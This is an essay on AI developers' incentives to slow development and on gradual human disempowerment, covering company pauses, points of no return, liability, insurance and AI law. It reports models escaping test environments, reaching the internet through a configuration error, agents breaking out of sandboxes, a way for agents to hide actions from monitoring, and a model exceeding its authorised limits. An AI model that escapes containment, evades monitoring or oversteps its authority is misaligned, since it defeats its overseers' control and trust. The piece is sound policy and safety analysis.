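In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more dangerous. It dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company was unusually frank that competition was the reason.

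In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They feared that AI would soon speed up its own development beyond anybody's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement's website lists Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's founders, among the signatories.

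Engineers may lose influence early, but their statement is about losing control of AI and does not mention losing their jobs or their influence inside the companies. Signing it required little sacrifice. They asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself, and they did not threaten to resign or refuse to work on the research that worried them.

The first pauses followed accidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

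That second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some used previously unknown flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed those flaws and restarted training on 1 October. Three weeks later, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published a review from earlier in the year. Among other weaknesses, they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

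OpenAI also gave up a product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This probably cost OpenAI more than the 11 days without training did. But a model that exceeds its authority is hard to sell to customers such as banks, as well as dangerous, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it.

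Legal and political pressure on OpenAI was growing at the same time. The company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might have consulted a lawyer. By September it also faced inquiries in Washington. OpenAI gave security as the reason for its pauses, which is a good reason, but outsiders cannot tell how much legal pressure contributed.

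On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth. Not everyone took this at face value. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* noted that the calls came soon after one of Anthropic's leading researchers had resigned, and reported that China had described them as a "Cold War tactic". A general slowdown would also help whoever is ahead stay ahead.

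On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This fits the shared-fate argument better than anything Anthropic had done before. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents". Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and a better-aligned model before going further. It moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other staff to follow, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

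Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not act alone to slow the whole frontier. Delaying its own model is consistent with that conclusion, but it is an action rather than just a statement. The founders, whose shares were locked up, would bear much of any fall in the share price. But the pause covers one stage of one model, and smaller research continues. It also lasts only six weeks, a delay that a late shipment of chips could cause.

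| 2026 | What happened | Cost so far | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None | Competition |
| July | Staff ask for tools to slow AI research | Very little | Sudden loss of control |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | About two weeks | A model escaped its test environment |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
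| September | Company heads endorse a slower pace | None at first | Dangers of faster AI research |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Safeguards not yet good enough |

None of these steps responded to a slow loss of influence. Amodei's second essay, which accompanied the delay, proposes that American law require tests focused on biological and cyber threats, loss of control over the system, and national security. A failure in any of these areas could hurt a developer suddenly. A reliable claims-handling system would presumably pass these tests and the certification that Tan proposes.

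OpenAI came closest to an exception. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The founder in the earlier scenario lost control because he could no longer judge his systems' proposals, and such limits might have kept the gap in intelligence small enough for him to cope. They would not obviously help the claims handler, who lost their job long before anyone built a superintelligence. The limits are also only a proposal, and they would be hard to enforce without agreement on how to measure intelligence beyond the human level.

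Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also says that responsible policies spread through recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the recruiting effect is real and usually good, though new hires may exaggerate how much the policy mattered to them. He is less impressed by the broader claim that Anthropic makes sacrifices for its mission. He says it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

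A bad reputation among engineers hurts an AI company quickly, unlike a loss of influence in thirty years. Concern for that reputation could make companies care about workers and voters too, if enough recruits asked about them. So far, recruits seem to be asking about safety from accidents, misuse and rogue systems, and those are the issues companies have acted on.

Amodei also says that only a law can make everyone comply. When Barnett wrote, he knew of no AI company lobbying for a general slowdown. By the end of 2026 the heads of the biggest AI companies were publicly asking for something close to that, which suggests that at least some of them feel trapped in a race. A sceptic could reply that DuPont also came to support industry-wide rules when it stood to gain from them. Either way, the AI executives want to slow the arrival of more powerful systems, and they have not proposed slowing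 sales of the ones that insurers are already buying.

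## Whether there is still time to act when developers feel the cost

AI executives may start to worry about the gradual loss of influence only when they lose some themselves. In the earlier scenario, that starts to happen to the founder in year 15. He might then want to stop the process as badly as the claims handler did ten years before. That would matter only if it were still possible to intervene, and he couldn't tell from his own experience when it stopped being possible.

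### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the takeover date matters less than the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before any AI system controls anything. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down. People who had meant to act then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when fewer interests opposed them.

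The point of no return may come before it shows in economic statistics. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to change that. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth sped up only around 1850. Kokotajlo does not claim that AI must follow this pattern, and he accepts that the point of no return could also come as growth speeds up or years later. The precedent also counts against the shared-fate argument, because the merchants and rulers who profited from the conquests were still gaining when it became too late for everyone else.

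A small industry can grow very fast without showing up in national figures. *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026), written by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes work by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, who estimate that the American AI economy is growing by about 2,000% a year and ask why this is hard to see in GDP. Anthropic has an interest in impressive numbers, but the arithmetic is simple. If the rest of the economy stands still, an industry that starts at 0.01% of the economy and grows at that rate reaches about 0.2% after a year, which hardly anyone would notice, and more than 4% after two.

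There may also be a long delay between AI being able to do a job and AI doing it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Ten years would be long enough to pass many laws, but firms would spend those years signing contracts and closing departments, which would gradually end the chance to act.

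There may be no single day when the loss of control becomes irreversible. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose control over several years, and that this may already have begun. Asking how quickly the loss gets harder to reverse is therefore more useful than looking for the date when it becomes permanent.

### Two clocks

Suppose a country could undo its reliance on AI this year at a cost of 1% of national income, and that the cost rises every year as firms reorganise and people forget how to do the work. Suppose also that those who want to undo it could today force through a measure costing as much as 20% of national income, but that their power to do so shrinks every year. The window closes when the cost of reversal exceeds what they can force through. (All the numbers are invented.)

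| Pace of change | Cost of reversal rises | Power to reverse falls | Window closes | The founder at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% a year | 10% a year | Year 8 | Still gaining influence |
| Medium | 15% a year | 5% a year | Year 16 | Starting to lose control |
| Slow | 10% a year | 2% a year | Year 26 | Lost most of it by year 18 |

At the fast pace, the founder's own losses come far too late to help. At the medium pace, they seem to come just in time, but he still has to persuade others and get a law passed. If that took three years, he would be about two years too late.

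However, a founder who changes sides brings money and expertise. If his support doubled the power of those who wanted reversal, the medium-pace window would stay open until about year 19, and he could succeed. He would have to move quickly, because by year 18 he has lost most of his influence. At the slow pace there is plenty of time, but the founder has little power to contribute for most of it. The shared-fate argument is therefore strongest if the change is slow and the founder recognises it almost as soon as it starts.

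### Why reversal gets harder

The clearest account of dependence on AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who has since taken charge of Meta's AI models. It describes how a company that won't let AI guide its decisions falls behind one that will. Once AI-run companies set the pace, their competitors need more AI to keep up. Managers hand over emails, then projects, then whole departments, and the people who used to do the work lose the skills to take it back. Eventually, switching the systems off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

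An insurer that replaced its claims handlers in year 5 could rehire many of them in year 6. By year 15, some would have retired, others would have forgotten the rules, and the rules would have changed. The insurer would need to train new handlers with hardly anyone left to teach them. If employers have already been hiring fewer beginners, as the payroll records suggest, this loss of skill starts before any department closes.

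Countries sometimes end an expensive dependence. In 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. But the companies had seven years to do it and could buy replacements from Ericsson or Nokia. An insurer that wanted to stop using AI would have to replace it with people, and switching to another AI supplier would not return the work to its claims handlers.

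Workers lose leverage at the same time. Irwin and colleagues rely on an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that new technology makes most people better off only if it raises what an extra worker adds to output and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. A strike by claims handlers in year 2 would stop the insurer paying claims, but by year 6 the insurer would no longer need them. Though their union might still have lawyers and savings, it could no longer make employers negotiate by threatening to strike.

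A government that depends on money from AI companies faces a similar problem. If those companies provide 5% of its income and a pause halves their payments for a year, the government loses 2.5% of its income. If they provide 60%, it loses 30%, and ministers would have to cut pensions like the retired teacher's. They could refuse a pause for decent reasons, such as protecting those pensions, and the teacher might agree with them.

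These changes need not happen together, and they can still be reversed while any one of them is far from complete. A country that had automated its insurance companies but still relied on income tax would have lost some of its skills but kept most of its political freedom to change course.

### Fixing the problem as it appears

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson finds the slowness of the process reassuring. In an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup, the danger may become obvious only when it is too late to resist, and powerful systems or people will be fighting back. He argues that a gradual loss of influence, by contrast, would give people time to understand it as it happens and to respond far better than they could today. They could also use AI to help, since the scenario usually assumes systems that are somewhat misaligned but not trying to sabotage anyone. He suggests leaving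 most of the work until then.

He adds that the underlying problem may not last. Developers could have millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, work on alignment for years while people were losing influence. If those systems were good enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they were too misaligned to make any, he thinks people would probably notice, unless the systems were hiding it, which would be the older danger of power-seeking AI.

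Slow harm gives people more to observe, but four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about whether AI or remote work has kept young people from getting their first jobs. Lost jobs are the easiest part of the harm to count. If the dispute takes another four years to settle and a law takes three more, the law would come eleven years after the release, which is well in time at the slow pace in the table but too late at the fast one.

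AI advisers could shorten that delay, but leaders would have to listen. Someone replying to Davidson asked why politicians so often appoint bad advisers when good ones are available. Another reply suggested that advisers might warn people adequately about death or destitution but not about ending up with a much worse future than they could have had. For example, if a founder asks his AI whether he is in danger, it might honestly answer no even though he is losing his influence.

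Arguing against his own view, Davidson suggests that people who profit from handing over control might stop caring what happens in twenty years, and that AI companies might do less research into what people lose. He doubts it would go that far, but if it did, the evidence he expects people to act on would shrink as the problem got worse.

Past recoveries from bad governments may also be a poor guide. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to governments needing them. People who survived a bad government could later replace it, but a government that needed nobody's work might be harder to outlast.

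### Early gains and the resistance they pay for

People who profit from AI can use the profits to prevent a response while everyone else is still studying the problem. X-Risk Daily (2026), a news digest, reported that Donald Trump cancelled an executive order on AI safety on 21 May 2026, hours before he was due to sign it, after Musk, Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks intervened. The order would have set up voluntary checks on new models before release and given the government up to 90 days to carry them out.

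The draft ruled out compulsory licensing, but Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a later administration could make the checks compulsory. X-Risk Daily noted that Musk and Meta disputed the reported timing, and that Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump only after the decision, so it is unclear how much difference either company made. If the report is broadly right, the objection to a mild measure was that it might lead to a stronger one. Davidson's approach depends on being able to start with mild measures and strengthen them.

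Developers do not always push in that direction. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew its support for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from many lawsuits, and endorsed legislation requiring outside safety audits, according to X-Risk Daily. Companies that expect some regulation may prefer rules they find acceptable. This helps prevent accidents, which the companies also want to avoid. But a rule that kept insurers employing people would reduce AI companies' sales, so they have little reason to support it.

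### People who lose first can still act

If the people a founder's product harms can stop him, disempowerment can be prevented even when he fears nothing for himself. It then helps that some people are hurt early, while elections, courts and unions still work. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and is sceptical of most AI regulation, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with people objecting and the government responding.

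Workers have already won some limits on AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and got a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in 2024, and their next contract kept restrictions on automation. Both groups could halt valuable work, and both acted before machines could do their jobs. Claims handlers are in a weaker position because only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and graduates who can't get hired cannot strike.

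Lawsuits can make a developer pay within a few years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on books the company had bought was lawful, so the payment was for the illegal copies. An author whose readers now prefer Claude can't recover the lost income, and neither can a claims handler whose work AI takes over, because courts don't generally make a company compensate people who lose out to its better or cheaper product.

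Voting is the broadest remedy, but it works only if the people who lose out agree. In the earlier scenario, the claims handler loses her job in year 5 and the teacher's vote starts to lose influence in year 8, so for three years the harm is obvious and votes still count. Meanwhile, the teacher's pension is rising because the government taxes AI profits. He may sympathise with the claims handler and still vote for the party that promises to leave the AI companies alone.

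Early losses will therefore prompt effective action only if people can see that AI caused them, those who lose influence can stop something that employers or ministers need, and their government depends on them more than on the AI companies. If acting alone could drive its AI industry to a neighbouring country, the government will need other countries to act too.

What the losers ask for also matters. If a government gave the claims handler a generous income for life, she would be much better off and have less reason to protest, but she would have no more say than before. The payments would then reduce the pressure that was supposed to protect everybody's influence. The money might still be worth having, particularly for someone with rent to pay. A law giving her a vote on how her employer used AI would protect more of her influence, though less of her income.

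### Making developers pay sooner

The founder in the earlier example went ahead when his loss would come in year 30 and held back when it would come before about year 5.6. A measure that imposed a loss on him within five years could therefore change his decision, even if the damage took decades to appear, as long as the measure also applied to his rivals.

Liability is the usual suggestion. Ball, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), explains why it falls short even for a sudden disaster. Suppose a criminal uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would be insolvent long before it had paid in full, so the damage it could not pay for gives it no further reason to be careful.

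Baker replies that the incentive is too small but not negligible. He assumes that a company worth $800 billion is bankrupt once it owes $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. Safety spending has diminishing returns, so in his model the company spends about $13 million, while society would want it to spend about $35 million.

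Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November. By Baker's method, its incentive would now be $75 million, still less than a sixth of what society would want. Growth raises this incentive, but it also means that more of the economy would be using the company's systems when something went wrong.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), law student Ben Gil Friedman proposes that an AI company that causes a catastrophe should pay until its money runs out, and that its competitors should then cover the remaining damage in proportion to how risky they are. Regulators could estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. American insurers similarly pay into funds that cover customers of failed insurers. The scheme would give each AI company a financial reason to watch the others and share safety methods, a reason that fear for its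 own future does not provide.

Friedman accepts that his scheme depends on courts finding somebody liable. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* would make that easier by treating advanced AI as American law treats other exceptionally dangerous activities, where the operator pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. This would help victims of a cyberattack a great deal, but not the teacher, because he could not show that he had suffered an injury the law recognises.

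Insurance would turn a possible future loss into a yearly bill. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers of boilers and buildings insist on inspections and charge more for greater risks. Some insurers are excluding AI losses while others sell special cover for them, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal backstop for disasters too large for private insurers. It also proposes licensing organisations to verify that companies meet safety standards. The backstop could make cover available, but taxpayers would bear part of a cost that liability was meant to put on developers.

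Insurers also need a way to price something that has never happened. The US Treasury already asks them to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests doing the same for AI. Somebody could extend the exercise to slow harm by asking lenders how many mortgages would default if every insurer stopped employing claims handlers within five years. The answer would help a finance minister, but nobody could charge an AI company for the losses.

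Deferred pay reaches individuals directly, and longer lock-ups would keep Anthropic's founders' money at stake for more than the year or so they have accepted. But shares may rise while other people lose influence, so a founder who had to hold his for twenty years would be more attached to the company's growth. A government could instead tie the number of shares he received to typical wages, so that a 30% fall in wages would cost him 30% of his shares and he would lose money along with the claims handler. But one company has little control over a country's wages, and he could reasonably complain that he was paying for his rivals' sales.

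A developer feels the cost of a failed audit at once, because it may have to delay a product. Ball and former Biden AI adviser Ben Buchanan have jointly asked Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims, X-Risk Daily reported. Critics, including analysts at the Cato Institute, warned that requiring approval before release could become a "kill switch" for innovation. An auditor could look for early signs of disempowerment inside a developer, such as how often staff overrule the AI and whether they are right to. But dependence mostly builds up among customers. An auditor at an AI company would not see that 400 insurers could no longer settle claims by hand, unless regulators made the insurers practise doing it.

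Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass their proposed tax on AI use early, before reliance on AI revenue removes the incentive to do so. A 10% rate would add ten cents to each dollar a customer spent on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The AI company would pay the tax, but the cloud company running the model would calculate it, because developers could misreport their usage. The cloud company would check the count from outside, fall back on average usage for similar models if that failed, and inspect the system itself as a last resort. Models that people run on their own computers are an unsolved problem, and countries with large AI industries might block the tax.

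Even without its exemption for business customers, their tax would do little to save the claims handlers' jobs. In the earlier example, an insurer replaced $10 million of wages with a $1 million AI service. A 10% tax would reduce its saving from $9 million to $8.9 million, and the rate would have to reach 900% for the AI service to cost as much as the handlers. At any realistic rate, the tax would raise money but change few decisions about jobs.

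A government that depends on a tax on AI use also has a reason to want more AI use. To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone some money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes and not need the government to vote them a new payment each year. They would still need the government to protect their property, and a later government could change the rules, but taking away something people own is usually harder than failing to renew a benefit.

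### What the law covers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2.1 billion, which its executives would feel immediately.

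The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", so the Commission could try to apply it to a slow loss of influence. But the code of practice that many developers have signed requires them to always assess only these four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. An insurer's claims-handling system that works as the insurer intends presents none of these risks.

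A separate part of the EU's AI Act comes closer, requiring human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring, access to public benefits, and pricing of life and health insurance, so that somebody can understand and override the system. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties protect people's ability to correct individual decisions, but an insurer could comply with one trained supervisor in place of fifty claims handlers.

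| Law or agreement | Main requirement | Does it cover slow loss of influence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks | Perhaps, under the broad definition |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Human oversight, from December 2027 | Partly, for individual decisions |
| California's act | Publish safety plans and report incidents | No |
| New York's act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | No |
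| Illinois legislation | Outside safety audits | Only if auditors looked for it |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No |

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment could do far more harm than that without a single incident. New York's RAISE Act focuses on similar disasters. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to set up a board committee, but the Associated Press described it as a way for them to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

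Some older laws do more to protect influence, although legislators did not write them with the end of human work in mind. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and when their employer introduces AI, the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense. If the employer plans mass redundancies, the council can insist on negotiating compensation. The council cannot make an insurer keep its claims handlers, but it gives them a say before the decision takes effect, while the company still needs their cooperation. A workplace needs at least five employees eligible to vote to have a council, so this protection disappears if automation goes far enough.
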